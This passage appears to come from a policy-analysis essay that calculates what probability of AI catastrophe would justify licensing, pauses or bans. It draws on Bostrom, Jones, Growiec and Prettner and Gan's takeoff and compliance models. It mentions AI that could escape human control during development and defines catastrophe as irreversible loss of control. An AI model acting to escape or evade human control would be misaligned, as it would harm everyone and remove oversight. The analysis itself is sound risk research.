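| p* per year, counting only Americans | 0.003% | 0.21% |
| p* per year, counting everyone | 0.0001% | 0.009% |

Direct costs are at most a tenth of the total in either case. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of about 0.1% a year should support licensing in the low case, but in the high case only if foreign lives count too. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise put the risk at about 0.0016% a year, which would justify licensing only in the low case, and only if everyone's life counts.

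High costs and a captured agency together raise p* to 0.21% a year, but neither alone raises it above 0.1%. With high costs and an effectiveness of 10%, p* is 0.04%. With low costs and a captured agency's effectiveness of 2%, it is 0.015%. With both high costs and a captured agency, cutting the delay from three months to 30 days would lower p* to about 0.12%, and restoring the agency's ability to recognise dangerous models would lower it even more.

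Licensing looks less attractive if audits are already in place. In the low case, moving from the $500 million audits to a licence costs another $9.5 billion a year and removes another 9% of the risk, so the probability needed to justify the move is still about 0.003%. In the high case, the move costs another $145.5 billion but removes only another 1% of the risk. If only American lives count, justifying it requires a probability of 0.43% a year, more than four times Ord's estimate. If the captured agency reduced risk no more than the auditors did, no probability of catastrophe would justify the extra cost.

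## How much risk justifies halting or delaying AI development?

Almost all of a moratorium's cost is the loss of AI's benefits, which people would have received only if AI didn't cause a catastrophe first. The formula used so far, p* = C/(eL), counts those benefits in full even if a catastrophe would have destroyed them, so it overstates p*, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify a moratorium.

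### A formula for forgone benefits

Suppose a government could permanently ban advanced AI. Let B be the benefits AI would bring if it went well, and L the loss from a catastrophe, both compared with a world without advanced AI. If nobody bans it, AI causes a catastrophe with probability p and brings the benefits with probability 1 − p. The ban therefore costs (1 − p) × B on average. If it removes a fraction e of the risk, it prevents an average loss of p × e × L, so it is worthwhile when

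p × e × L > (1 − p) × B

Moving the terms that contain p to the left gives p × (B + eL) > B, and so

p* = B/(B + eL)

If B is 1% of eL, the old formula gives 1% and the new one gives 0.99%, so the correction hardly matters when B is this small. But for a ban with B at 34 times eL, the old formula gives 3,400%, which would mean that even a certain catastrophe couldn't justify the ban. The new formula gives 97%. It leaves out the cost of enforcing the ban, C, which the government would pay whether or not a catastrophe would have happened without the ban. Adding C to the top of the fraction corrects this.

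### Bostrom's 97%

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk people alive today could take without lowering their life expectancy. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence, but he assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

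A successful launch therefore adds 1,360 years to the average life, and a catastrophe takes away 40. If the ban is fully effective, p* is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

At that level, a ban makes sense only to people who are almost sure of disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose call for a global ban Bostrom criticises, think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so they could accept his arithmetic and still want the ban. Someone who accepted the arithmetic but put the risk at 90% could not support the ban, at least if length of life were all that mattered.

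The result is much lower if AI does less for health. If it added only 20 years to the average life, perhaps because nobody could stop ageing, p* would be 20/60, or 33%. If it also made each year of life twice as good, p* would be 67%.

The value of p* also depends on how much people care about years in the distant future. Applying Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3% a year to the two death rates in the 1,400-year case lowers p* from 97% to 44%. People may also value their thousandth extra year less than their first, and Bostrom accepts that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. His adjustment for this, taken from health economics, lowers p* only from 97% to about 93%.

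### Is more income worth the risk?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the working-paper version of the 2024 study of whether to develop AI at all, starts with income instead of lifespan. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, so the first year of AI is worth it. At a 2% annual risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, and people should never switch the AI on.

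As people get richer, they value extra income less and a year of life more. In the example with a 1% risk, they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra income falls, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

When the coefficient is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. Jones calculates that people should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. When the coefficient is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and the average American has already reached six-sevenths of it. In that case, Jones calculates that people should stop running the AI after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

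Jones also considers a one-time choice between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it, with all the risk at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth taking, which is also p* for a fully effective permanent ban.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
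| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When the coefficient is 2, infinite income raises p* only from 4.9% to 7.1%, but halving the death rate raises it to 29%. The value of extra years of life diminishes more slowly than the value of extra income, and those years can be compared directly with the years extinction would take away.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner make a similar comparison and reach the limits already mentioned: 0.28% if extinction would come immediately, and 1.2% if the main danger comes fifty years later. The 0.28% assumes a coefficient of 1.5, growth of 30% a year with AI and a 3% discount rate. This limit is very sensitive to the coefficient, falling from 45% at a coefficient of 1 to about 0.001% at 2. With a coefficient of 1, their planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 42 years after AI took over. With a coefficient of 1.5,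 it would have to come at least 196 years after.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

The 0.28% limit is so low partly because Growiec and Prettner put an extremely high value on life. Working backwards from their results suggests that they treat today's consumption as about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. With a coefficient of 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the greatest possible well-being, so AI can hardly improve their lives. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If Growiec and Prettner had used Jones's value, their limit would have been about 16%.

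Bostrom's result is high because he assumes much longer lives and doesn't discount them. The table shows how much each assumption contributes by changing Jones's assumptions one at a time. Each change below Jones's two results is added to the ones above it.

| Assumptions | p* for a permanent ban |
|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, immediate extinction | 0.28% |
| The same, but with Jones's value of life | 16% |
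| Jones, coefficient of 2, 10% growth | 4.9% |
| Jones, AI also halves the death rate | 29% |
| AI instead raises life expectancy to 1,400 years | 50% |
| No discounting of future years | 93% |
| 40 years of life left without AI, instead of 100 | 97% |

Much of the gap therefore comes from a disagreement about how much AI will improve medicine. Someone who expects AI to make people richer but not healthier could reasonably support a permanent ban at a risk of about 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The risk would have to be far higher to justify a ban for someone who expects AI to end ageing, unless they also gave weight to future generations.

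The required probability, p*, also depends on what the ban covers. If it covered superintelligence but allowed specialised AI for medical research, people might get much of the longer life without the danger. Suppose the specialised systems raised life expectancy from 40 years to 720, about halfway to Bostrom's figure. People would then forgo 680 years under the ban instead of 1,360, and a catastrophe would take away 720. This would lower p* from 97% to 49%.

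### The price of a one-year delay

Few governments would consider giving up advanced AI forever. A delay sacrifices much less, because people still get the benefits later. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or a little over 0.7% of the world's population. If AI would have prevented all those deaths, a one-year delay would result in the deaths of about 0.7% of the people alive, and would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to make up for them.

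If the delay removes 10% of the risk, dividing 0.7% by 10% gives a required probability of 7%. The formula for forgone benefits gives 6.5%, which is lower because AI would save nobody if it caused a catastrophe. If the delay removes half the risk, both formulas give 1.4%.

AI probably wouldn't prevent every death. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of human-level AI would quickly reduce death rates, since new treatments need long clinical trials and more time to reach patients around the world. Even if medical progress is slow, though, a delay could lead to many deaths. If AI would prevent 1% of deaths in its first year, 2% in its second and eventually half, starting a year later pushes back the whole sequence. Over time, the additional deaths would add up to half of one year's deaths. The total would be smaller only if researchers can use the extra year to catch up, or if they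 would have found the same treatments without advanced AI.

How much longer the people saved would live also matters. If AI cured diseases but didn't slow ageing, the people saved might gain ten years each on average, compared with the 40 that extinction would take from the average person. The 0.7 points would then shrink to less than 0.2.

A delay also forgoes economic growth, and estimates of AI's effect on growth vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* assumes growth of 1.75% a year without an AI takeover, and notes that ageing populations and diminishing returns to research could make it lower. If AI could do all human work, the economy might eventually grow as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20–30% a year. Growiec and Prettner test rates from 5% to 40%. Energy shortages or limits on chip design could keep growth below this range. Economists who model AI as automating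 one task after another, as industrial robots did, tend to expect a much smaller effect.

If AI would raise annual growth from 2% to 10%, delaying it by one year would make consumption about 8% lower in every later year. Using Jones's value of life and a relative risk aversion coefficient of 2, the delay would have to reduce extinction risk by about 0.2 percentage points to make up for that loss. With a coefficient of 1, it would have to reduce the risk by about 0.7 points, the same reduction needed to make up for all the deaths in the year of delay.

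The table combines growth and deaths. The coefficient is 2 except in the last row, growth without AI is 2%, and each death counts as much as a death from extinction.

| Growth with AI | Share of deaths AI would prevent | Cost of a one-year delay, in points of risk | p* if e is 10% | p* if e is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | None | 0.008 | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.2 | 2% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.55 | 5.2% | 1.1% |
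| 30% | All | 0.95 | 8.7% | 1.9% |
| 30%, coefficient of 1 | All | 2 | 17% | 3.8% |

These figures slightly understate the case for delay. Even if a pause makes AI no safer, everyone AI would have killed lives a year longer. Counting that year would lower the required probabilities by up to about a sixth when e is 10%, and by less when e is 50%.

People who think AI will change little should find a one-year pause easy to accept because they would expect to lose little from it, but they often also think the risk is tiny. Someone who expects 30% growth and an end to disease has much more to lose from a delay, but such powerful AI could also be more dangerous. Combining a sceptic's view of the benefits with an enthusiast's view of AI's power would make a pause look much more attractive than it should, and the opposite combination would make it look much less attractive than it should.

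### How much would a pause reduce the risk?

There is little evidence on how much a pause would reduce the risk (e). Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey linked slow progress with a much lower risk. But progress might be slow because AI is hard to build, and AI that is hard to build might be less dangerous even without a pause. If AI is easy to build, a pause could reduce the risk by much less than the survey suggests.

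The main argument for a pause is that it would give safety research time to catch up. If AI would prevent all deaths, p* is 12% when a year of research removes 5% of the remaining risk, and 41% when it removes 1%. The timing of the pause may matter as much as its length. Before human-level AI exists, researchers must work on weaker systems that may differ from the ones they are worried about. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once they can test the real system in a controlled setting and use it to help with their work, so he favours a short pause at that point.

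Suppose a year's pause removes 3% of the risk if it starts now, but 20% if it starts when human-level AI first exists. The probability of catastrophe needed to justify the pause is then 19% for the early pause and 3.4% for the later one. The advantage of waiting depends on people recognising the right moment and still being able to stop. If AI could escape human control during development, or if a developer reached human-level AI in secret, the later pause might never happen.

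Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security might move AI research into secret military projects. Pausing too early might make people less willing to support another pause when they needed it. Work might continue in other countries, or the pause might become permanent without anyone choosing that.

He also warns of a compute overhang, the build-up of computing power during a pause. Suppose a pause removes 10% of the risk through safety research, but has a one-in-five chance of causing an overhang that raises the risk by 30%. On average, the overhang adds 6%, so e falls from 10% to 4% and p* rises from 6.5% to 15%. If the chance of an overhang were one in three, e would be zero, and no level of risk would justify the pause on safety grounds. A pause that also limited the production of AI chips would reduce this danger, but it would cost more.

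Some proposed delays are much longer than a year. The AI Futures Project has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and prevent all deaths, about 7% of the people alive would die because of the delay. The table shows how much of the risk the delay would have to remove to be worthwhile.

| Probability of catastrophe without the delay | Effectiveness needed if AI would prevent all deaths | Effectiveness needed if AI would prevent 10% of deaths |
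|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 63% | 6.3% |
| 5% | More than 100% | 13% |

The 75% is the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure for development at full speed. Someone who accepts it should support the ten-year delay even if it would improve safety very little, partly because a catastrophe would probably destroy the benefits of AI. At a risk of 5%, the delay can't be justified if AI would prevent all deaths, even if the delay made AI completely safe. These results include only people alive today and leave out growth.

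### Counting future generations

Much of the case for a long delay depends on counting people who haven't been born yet. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a one-year delay gives up about a millionth of that future. If the delay would remove 10% of the risk (an e of 10%), the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it is about 0.001%. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best in theory if they made humanity more likely to survive.

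From this point of view, the main downside of delay is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and safe superintelligence would remove them. A one-year delay then lowers the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, and p* rises to 1% if e is 10%. Waiting longer makes sense as long as each extra year reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds to the risk from everything else.

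Concern for the future gives much less support to a permanent ban, which would deprive future generations of AI's benefits too. When Jones gives the future more weight in the case with infinite income and a coefficient of 2, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect death rates, but rises from about 30% to 91% if AI halves them. The limit rises partly because Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so lower death rates make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example where AI doubles everyone's lifespan but the number of births stays the same, the limit is 50%.

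Jones's calculation compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people can develop it later and more safely, future generations get most of the benefits at lower risk. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future could therefore reject a permanent ban at a 50% risk of catastrophe but support a delay of several decades at 5%.

### Do people value only their own years of life?

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for considering only people alive today. This focus is surprising because Bostrom's earlier work did much to draw attention to people in the far future. Counting only the years living people have left also omits other things they may want, such as for their children to have children or for humanity to continue after they die.

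How much valuing humanity's survival changes p* depends on how many years of life AI would add. Suppose the average person values humanity's survival as much as 40 extra years of their own life. A catastrophe then takes away the equivalent of 80 years instead of 40. If AI would add 20 years of life, p* falls from 33% to 20%. If it would add 1,360 years, p* falls only from 97% to 94%. In the second case, p* would fall to 10% only if people valued humanity's survival as much as about 12,000 years of their own lives. Many people might, but it is hard to imagine a survey that could measure this.

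A related problem is that the models used by Jones and Bostrom treat a chance of extinction as the sum of individual risks, so a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. Jones accepts that many people would disagree and might want stricter limits. Survivors of a disaster that killed 10% of people could rebuild and have children, but nobody could after extinction. On the other hand, anyone who would accept the extinction risk for longer lives has to explain why they wouldn't accept the certain deaths, which are no worse in the models. Most people would find it monstrous to kill 90% of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years of life, but such a policy would pass Bostrom's simplest test.

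Bostrom doesn't claim that his models settle the question. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to concentrate too much on the specific numbers, and says he had planned a separate analysis that would include future generations. His focus on living people is closer to normal government practice than his critics' view is. At the 7% discount rate in US guidance, anyone born a century from now gets almost no weight. His results are therefore relevant to how governments make decisions, though this doesn't show that governments are right to decide that way.

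### Who would pay for a delay?

Living people also differ widely from the average. A one-year delay lowers the survival chance of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country by about 0.07 percentage points, so if the delay removes 10% of the risk, p* is 0.7%. For someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year, the same delay has a p* of 50%. Both figures assume that AI would have prevented the death.

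Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours earlier AI, because old and sick people are less able to wait for new treatments. Jones adds that extra income is worth more to the poor, so they have more reason to accept the risk. But if only a rich minority received the treatments and income at first, poorer people would share the danger of an early launch without getting most of its benefits.

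The people who control AI development may also have different interests from everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept more. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the decision, and suspect that these people are unusually willing to take such risks. A company head with a serious illness could gain from launching AI at a level of risk that most of the world should refuse.

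## How does the required probability change if rivals do not comply?

If a country or company pauses AI development but its rivals carry on, the pause removes less of the risk, and the rivals may overtake whoever paused. Both effects raise the required probability, p*.

### Averaging over compliance

Let q be the probability that rivals comply. The effectiveness of the pause, e, is then an average of two cases:

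e = q × e(all comply) + (1 − q) × e(alone)

Suppose a one-year pause removes 50% of the risk if everyone joins but only 5% if one country pauses alone, and the chance that the others join, q, is 30%. The expected share of risk removed, e, is then 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5%, or 18.5%. At the same cost, the required probability, p*, is 2.7 times what it would be if everyone were certain to comply. If q rose to 60%, e would rise to 32% and p* would fall by about two-fifths, so better ways to inspect rivals could be worth paying for long before anyone agrees to pause.

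Pausing alone could also raise the risk, for example by letting a more careless rival take the lead. If pausing alone raised the risk by 10%, e would be only 8% in the same example. If the chance that rivals comply were less than one in six, e would be negative.

The cost of a pause also depends on what rivals do. If AI would prevent all deaths, a one-year delay is as bad as adding about 0.7 percentage points of extinction risk. Some of that cost disappears if a rival carries on and shares its medicines, but the country that paused may lose its lead. Suppose its citizens think losing the lead would be as bad as a 2-point rise in extinction risk. If there is a 70% chance that rivals refuse to comply, the lost lead adds 1.4 points on average, which triples the cost of the pause. Under the formula for forgone benefits, the required probability, p*, is 1.4% if everyone is certain to comply and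 3.6% if there is a 30% chance that they will. Including the lost lead raises the 3.6% to 10%.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American AI companies and policymakers worry that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would count for so little.

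If losing the lead were only as bad as a 0.2-point rise in extinction risk, p* would fall from 10% to 4.3%. How bad losing the lead is also depends on whose interests count. One country gains some of the power that another loses, so someone who counts everyone equally should include only the harm to the world as a whole. That harm could still be large if the new leader used AI to oppress people. e already includes the added risk of a catastrophe under a careless leader.

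### Gan's takeoff model

The economist Li Gan has built a model that can produce figures for e(all comply) and e(alone). The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

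The model divides the danger in two. State hazard is the monthly risk of having AI of a given capability in use. Step hazard is the risk of training a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows, so it depends on how far AI advances. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. In any month,

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × share left by safety knowledge

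A year of safety research at the usual level reduces the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would otherwise be. The step hazard stops during a pause, but the state hazard continues because people keep using existing systems.

At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Each source contributes half of the hazard, and three-quarters of the total falls in roughly the last three months. The 18 months and the 75% are illustrative judgments from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which reports high uncertainty about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

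Gan also uses the group's 40% figure for a 12-month pause, although the group gave it for a cap on each company's risk. The model therefore assumes that a pause helps a great deal. Gan accepts that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard. The model is more useful for comparing what happens when rivals do and don't comply than for showing how dangerous AI is.

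### Pausing alone and pausing together

*Agreements Have a Clock* adds a second country, which starts six months behind the leader and learns about safety half as fast. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six, because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and puts the freed computing power into safety research, and to 27% if both countries pause. These figures imply an effectiveness of 64% for the lone pause and 66% for the joint one, so the required probability, p*, hardly depends on whether the rival complies.

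This result depends on the assumption that the danger ends as soon as one country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because its AI can then protect everyone. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, a race leads to catastrophe 99% of the time, and a pause by the leader alone lowers this only to 94%. That makes the pause about 5% effective, as in the example above. A 24-month joint pause leaves a 7% probability of catastrophe under the favourable assumption and 79% under the unfavourable one.

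| Policy | Catastrophe, if danger ends when one country finishes | Implied e | Catastrophe, if danger lasts until both finish | Implied e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | | 99% | |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 64% | 94% | 5% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 91% | 79% | 20% |
| Leader fixes its computing shares at 5% for research and 25% for safety | 41% | 49% | 86% | 13% |
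| Leader may use only older models for AI research | 87% | −9% | 97% | 2% |
| Leader caps its monthly risk | 97% | −21% | 99% | 0% |

Sharing safety research can partly make up for a rival's noncompliance. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the leader's lone pause lowers the probability from 94% to 47%, even when both countries have to finish before the danger ends. That raises the effectiveness of pausing alone from 5% to 50%. A government that expects its rival to refuse a pause could therefore still gain a lot by publishing its safety research, provided the rival uses it.

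### Domestic rules that raise global risk

Two of the rules in the table make the leader's own AI safer but the world more dangerous. If the follower didn't exist, the cap on monthly risk would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models would lower it to 68%. But both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff period, when AI is most capable. The follower then nearly catches up, and two countries are running very dangerous systems at once. The follower accounts for 13 of the 80 percentage points of risk in a race, and for 47 points under the cap.

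Fixing the share of computing power that goes to research works better because it spreads the delay over the whole period. The version in the table also requires much more safety research, which explains part of its advantage.

The AI Futures Project, like Bostrom, prefers to slow AI late. That makes sense if the rival is far behind or has also agreed to slow down. The group accepts that spending more time at lower levels of capability might be better if rivals can easily steal or copy the leader's models. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's discoveries reach the follower lets the leader pause for 15 months instead of 12, and lowers the probability of catastrophe after that pause from 29% to 18%. Better security can therefore lower the probability of catastrophe needed to justify pausing alone.

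### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

A joint pause can tempt countries to cheat. In the example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If its rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme, both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because the cheat's average payoff is then no higher than the 2.5 it would get from pausing.

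The time available to detect cheating shrinks as the pause goes on. Computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later progresses faster. In the example, a follower that started cheating at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it started after a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors therefore have to find cheating sooner, which costs more. At month 18.9, when the time left to respond falls below 6.9 months, monitoring becomes so expensive that both countries would rather race than pay for it.

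| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never holds |

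The dates are not forecasts, because they depend on how highly each country values control over the future, and Gan accepts that no evidence guides the choice of those values. The shrinking of the window depends much less on them. The window would stop shrinking if the agreement also halted the growth of computing power, but such an agreement would cost more and need more inspections.

A single value of q therefore describes a long pause poorly, since compliance may be likely in the first year and unlikely in the third. Compliance also depends on how dangerous governments think AI is. When Gan uses the takeoff model's own risks in the game, a 75% risk at full speed allows an agreement only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart if a rival cheats isn't believable. At a 25%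 risk, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement can hold for only about three days. A lower risk can thus weaken the case for a pause both by leaving less risk for it to prevent and by making rivals less likely to comply.

The pause proposed in *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence, would have to hold for five years despite this problem. As *Agreements Have a Clock* describes the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited facilities. Five years is more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example, so the plan needs much cheaper monitoring, faster responses or a greater shared interest in cooperation.

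### Rival companies

Companies within one country face a similar problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the danger. If they race, they complete the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they follow a common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 6%.

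If only one company adopts the same limit, the other two reduce research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one from the common limit. The limit's effectiveness is 92% if all three companies comply and 24% if only one does. With a 30% chance that the others comply, the expected effectiveness is 44%, and the required probability, p*, is about twice what it would be under a binding rule.

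Each company races because it gets the full commercial benefit of its own speed but counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. In the model, a racing company will accept another month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under the common limit, the three companies together would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.25 points. A voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't last, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

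The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, doesn't remove this incentive. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan finds that even if every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, because the companies would respond by racing faster.

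The 69 months shouldn't be read as the best speed for society, because the companies in the model ignore both the benefits of better AI to customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone else. If the common limit could delay AI by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 47%.

### What companies and governments are willing to do

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over a competitor. This fits Gan's finding that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But if two equally advanced companies both followed such a policy, neither would pause, however dangerous AI became.

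In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter's message. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wanted to be able to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Developing such tools delays no product, so a much lower probability of catastrophe would justify it than would justify a pause.

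Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps. Anthropic committed to taking the first, giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, without waiting for anyone else. The others require coordination, initially among companies in democratic countries and then between governments, including authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He supported restrictions on chip exports and better protection against model theft.

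Neither the US nor China has agreed to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the technology commentator Alberto wrote that President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", while President Xi called it a "Cold War playbook". The two countries have since taken a smaller step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could build some trust, but it doesn't commit either side to give up anything. For a pause that began now, 30% would probably be a generous estimate of q.

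Better inspection could raise that figure. Choussat and Khoja think a deal with China need not wait for new technology to prevent cheating, because the two countries could instead give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. It is less clear that either government would let the other's inspectors in, since the same access could expose valuable secrets.

### Is it worth acting alone?

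The best reason for the leader to act alone is that much of the danger may come from its own systems. In Gan's two-country race, the leader's AI accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk. Slowing the leader can also slow its rivals. The AI Futures Project argues that during a US pause, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If that is right, a calculation that treats Chinese progress as fixed greatly underestimates how effective a US pause would be.

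Acting alone can also persuade others to follow. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators soon after Amodei published the essay. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He says when job candidates told other companies they had chosen Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies became more interested in that practice.

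This is good evidence that companies will copy a safety measure that barely hinders them, but not that they will copy a burdensome one. Outside evaluators don't stop a company from training its next model, whereas a substantial slowdown would give competitors a chance to win its customers, so they would have less reason to follow. Zvi also objects, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that a company that stays at the front to set an example encourages others to build more powerful AI faster. Overall risk could then rise even if others copied the company's safety practices.

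A lead can also help in negotiations. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the US lead over China to gain time to manage the risks and to increase American leverage. But pausing alone uses up the lead, which in Gan's model is gone after 12 months. A rival that expects to catch up soon has less reason to make concessions.

### Promising to pause if others do

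A government can also promise to pause only if its rivals do. If they refuse, the pause never happens, so it neither costs anything nor reduces the risk. Apart from the cost of negotiating and inspecting, p* is therefore the same as if everyone were certain to comply, which is 1.4% in the example at the start of this section.

Pausing alone after rivals have refused removes 5% of the risk and costs 0.7 points, so it is justified only if the probability of catastrophe is at least 12%. If losing the lead costs another 2 points, the required probability rises to 35%. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should therefore offer a joint pause but not pause alone. If the danger ended when one country finished, and a lone pause removed 64% of the risk as in Gan's favourable case, the required probability would fall from 35% to 4%, and the same person should support both a joint pause and a lone one.

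Going first is easier to justify if it makes rivals more likely to join. Suppose rivals have a 10% chance of accepting an offer to pause but a 30% chance of joining a pause that has already begun. Starting the pause instead of offering it then requires a 13% probability of catastrophe, compared with 35% if going first persuades nobody. Most of the case for leading by example depends on this difference in rivals' chance of joining (q), and the evidence from outside evaluators is a weak guide to its size.

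Conditional promises have their own weakness, because if each side waits for proof that the other has stopped, neither may ever stop. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, offers companies one way around this. A single auditor tests the models of several developers, and all of them pause if any model fails. Companies then don't have to decide whether to trust their competitors' accounts of what they are doing, though a company outside the scheme could still overtake those in it.

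The AI Futures Project suggests an adjustable limit on risk for countries. The United States would start with the limit it could achieve alone, tighten it if China adopted similar rules, and loosen it if China sped up. This gives China something to gain by complying and reduces what the United States loses if China doesn't comply. But loosening the limit would mean accepting more danger from American AI just as the danger from Chinese AI was growing. At a high enough risk, carrying out the threat to loosen it would be worse for the United States than falling behind, so China might not believe the threat.

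## Do temporary and reversible restrictions need less risk to justify them?

A temporary restriction forgoes less of AI's benefits than a permanent one, so a lower probability of catastrophe is usually enough to justify it. How much lower depends on how much risk the restriction removes. If AI would prevent all deaths, a one-year delay is as bad as adding about 0.7 percentage points of extinction risk, and a one-month delay is as bad as adding about 0.06. A one-year pause that removes 10% of the risk is justified if the probability of catastrophe is at least 6.5% (the threshold p*). A one-month pause that removes a twelfth as much risk has the same p*, because it also forgoes a twelfth as much benefit. If the first month is unusually productive and removes 3% of the risk, p* for a one-month pause falls to 1.9%.

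A short pause can also let a government wait for better evidence before making a choice it can't undo. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

### A choice in two periods

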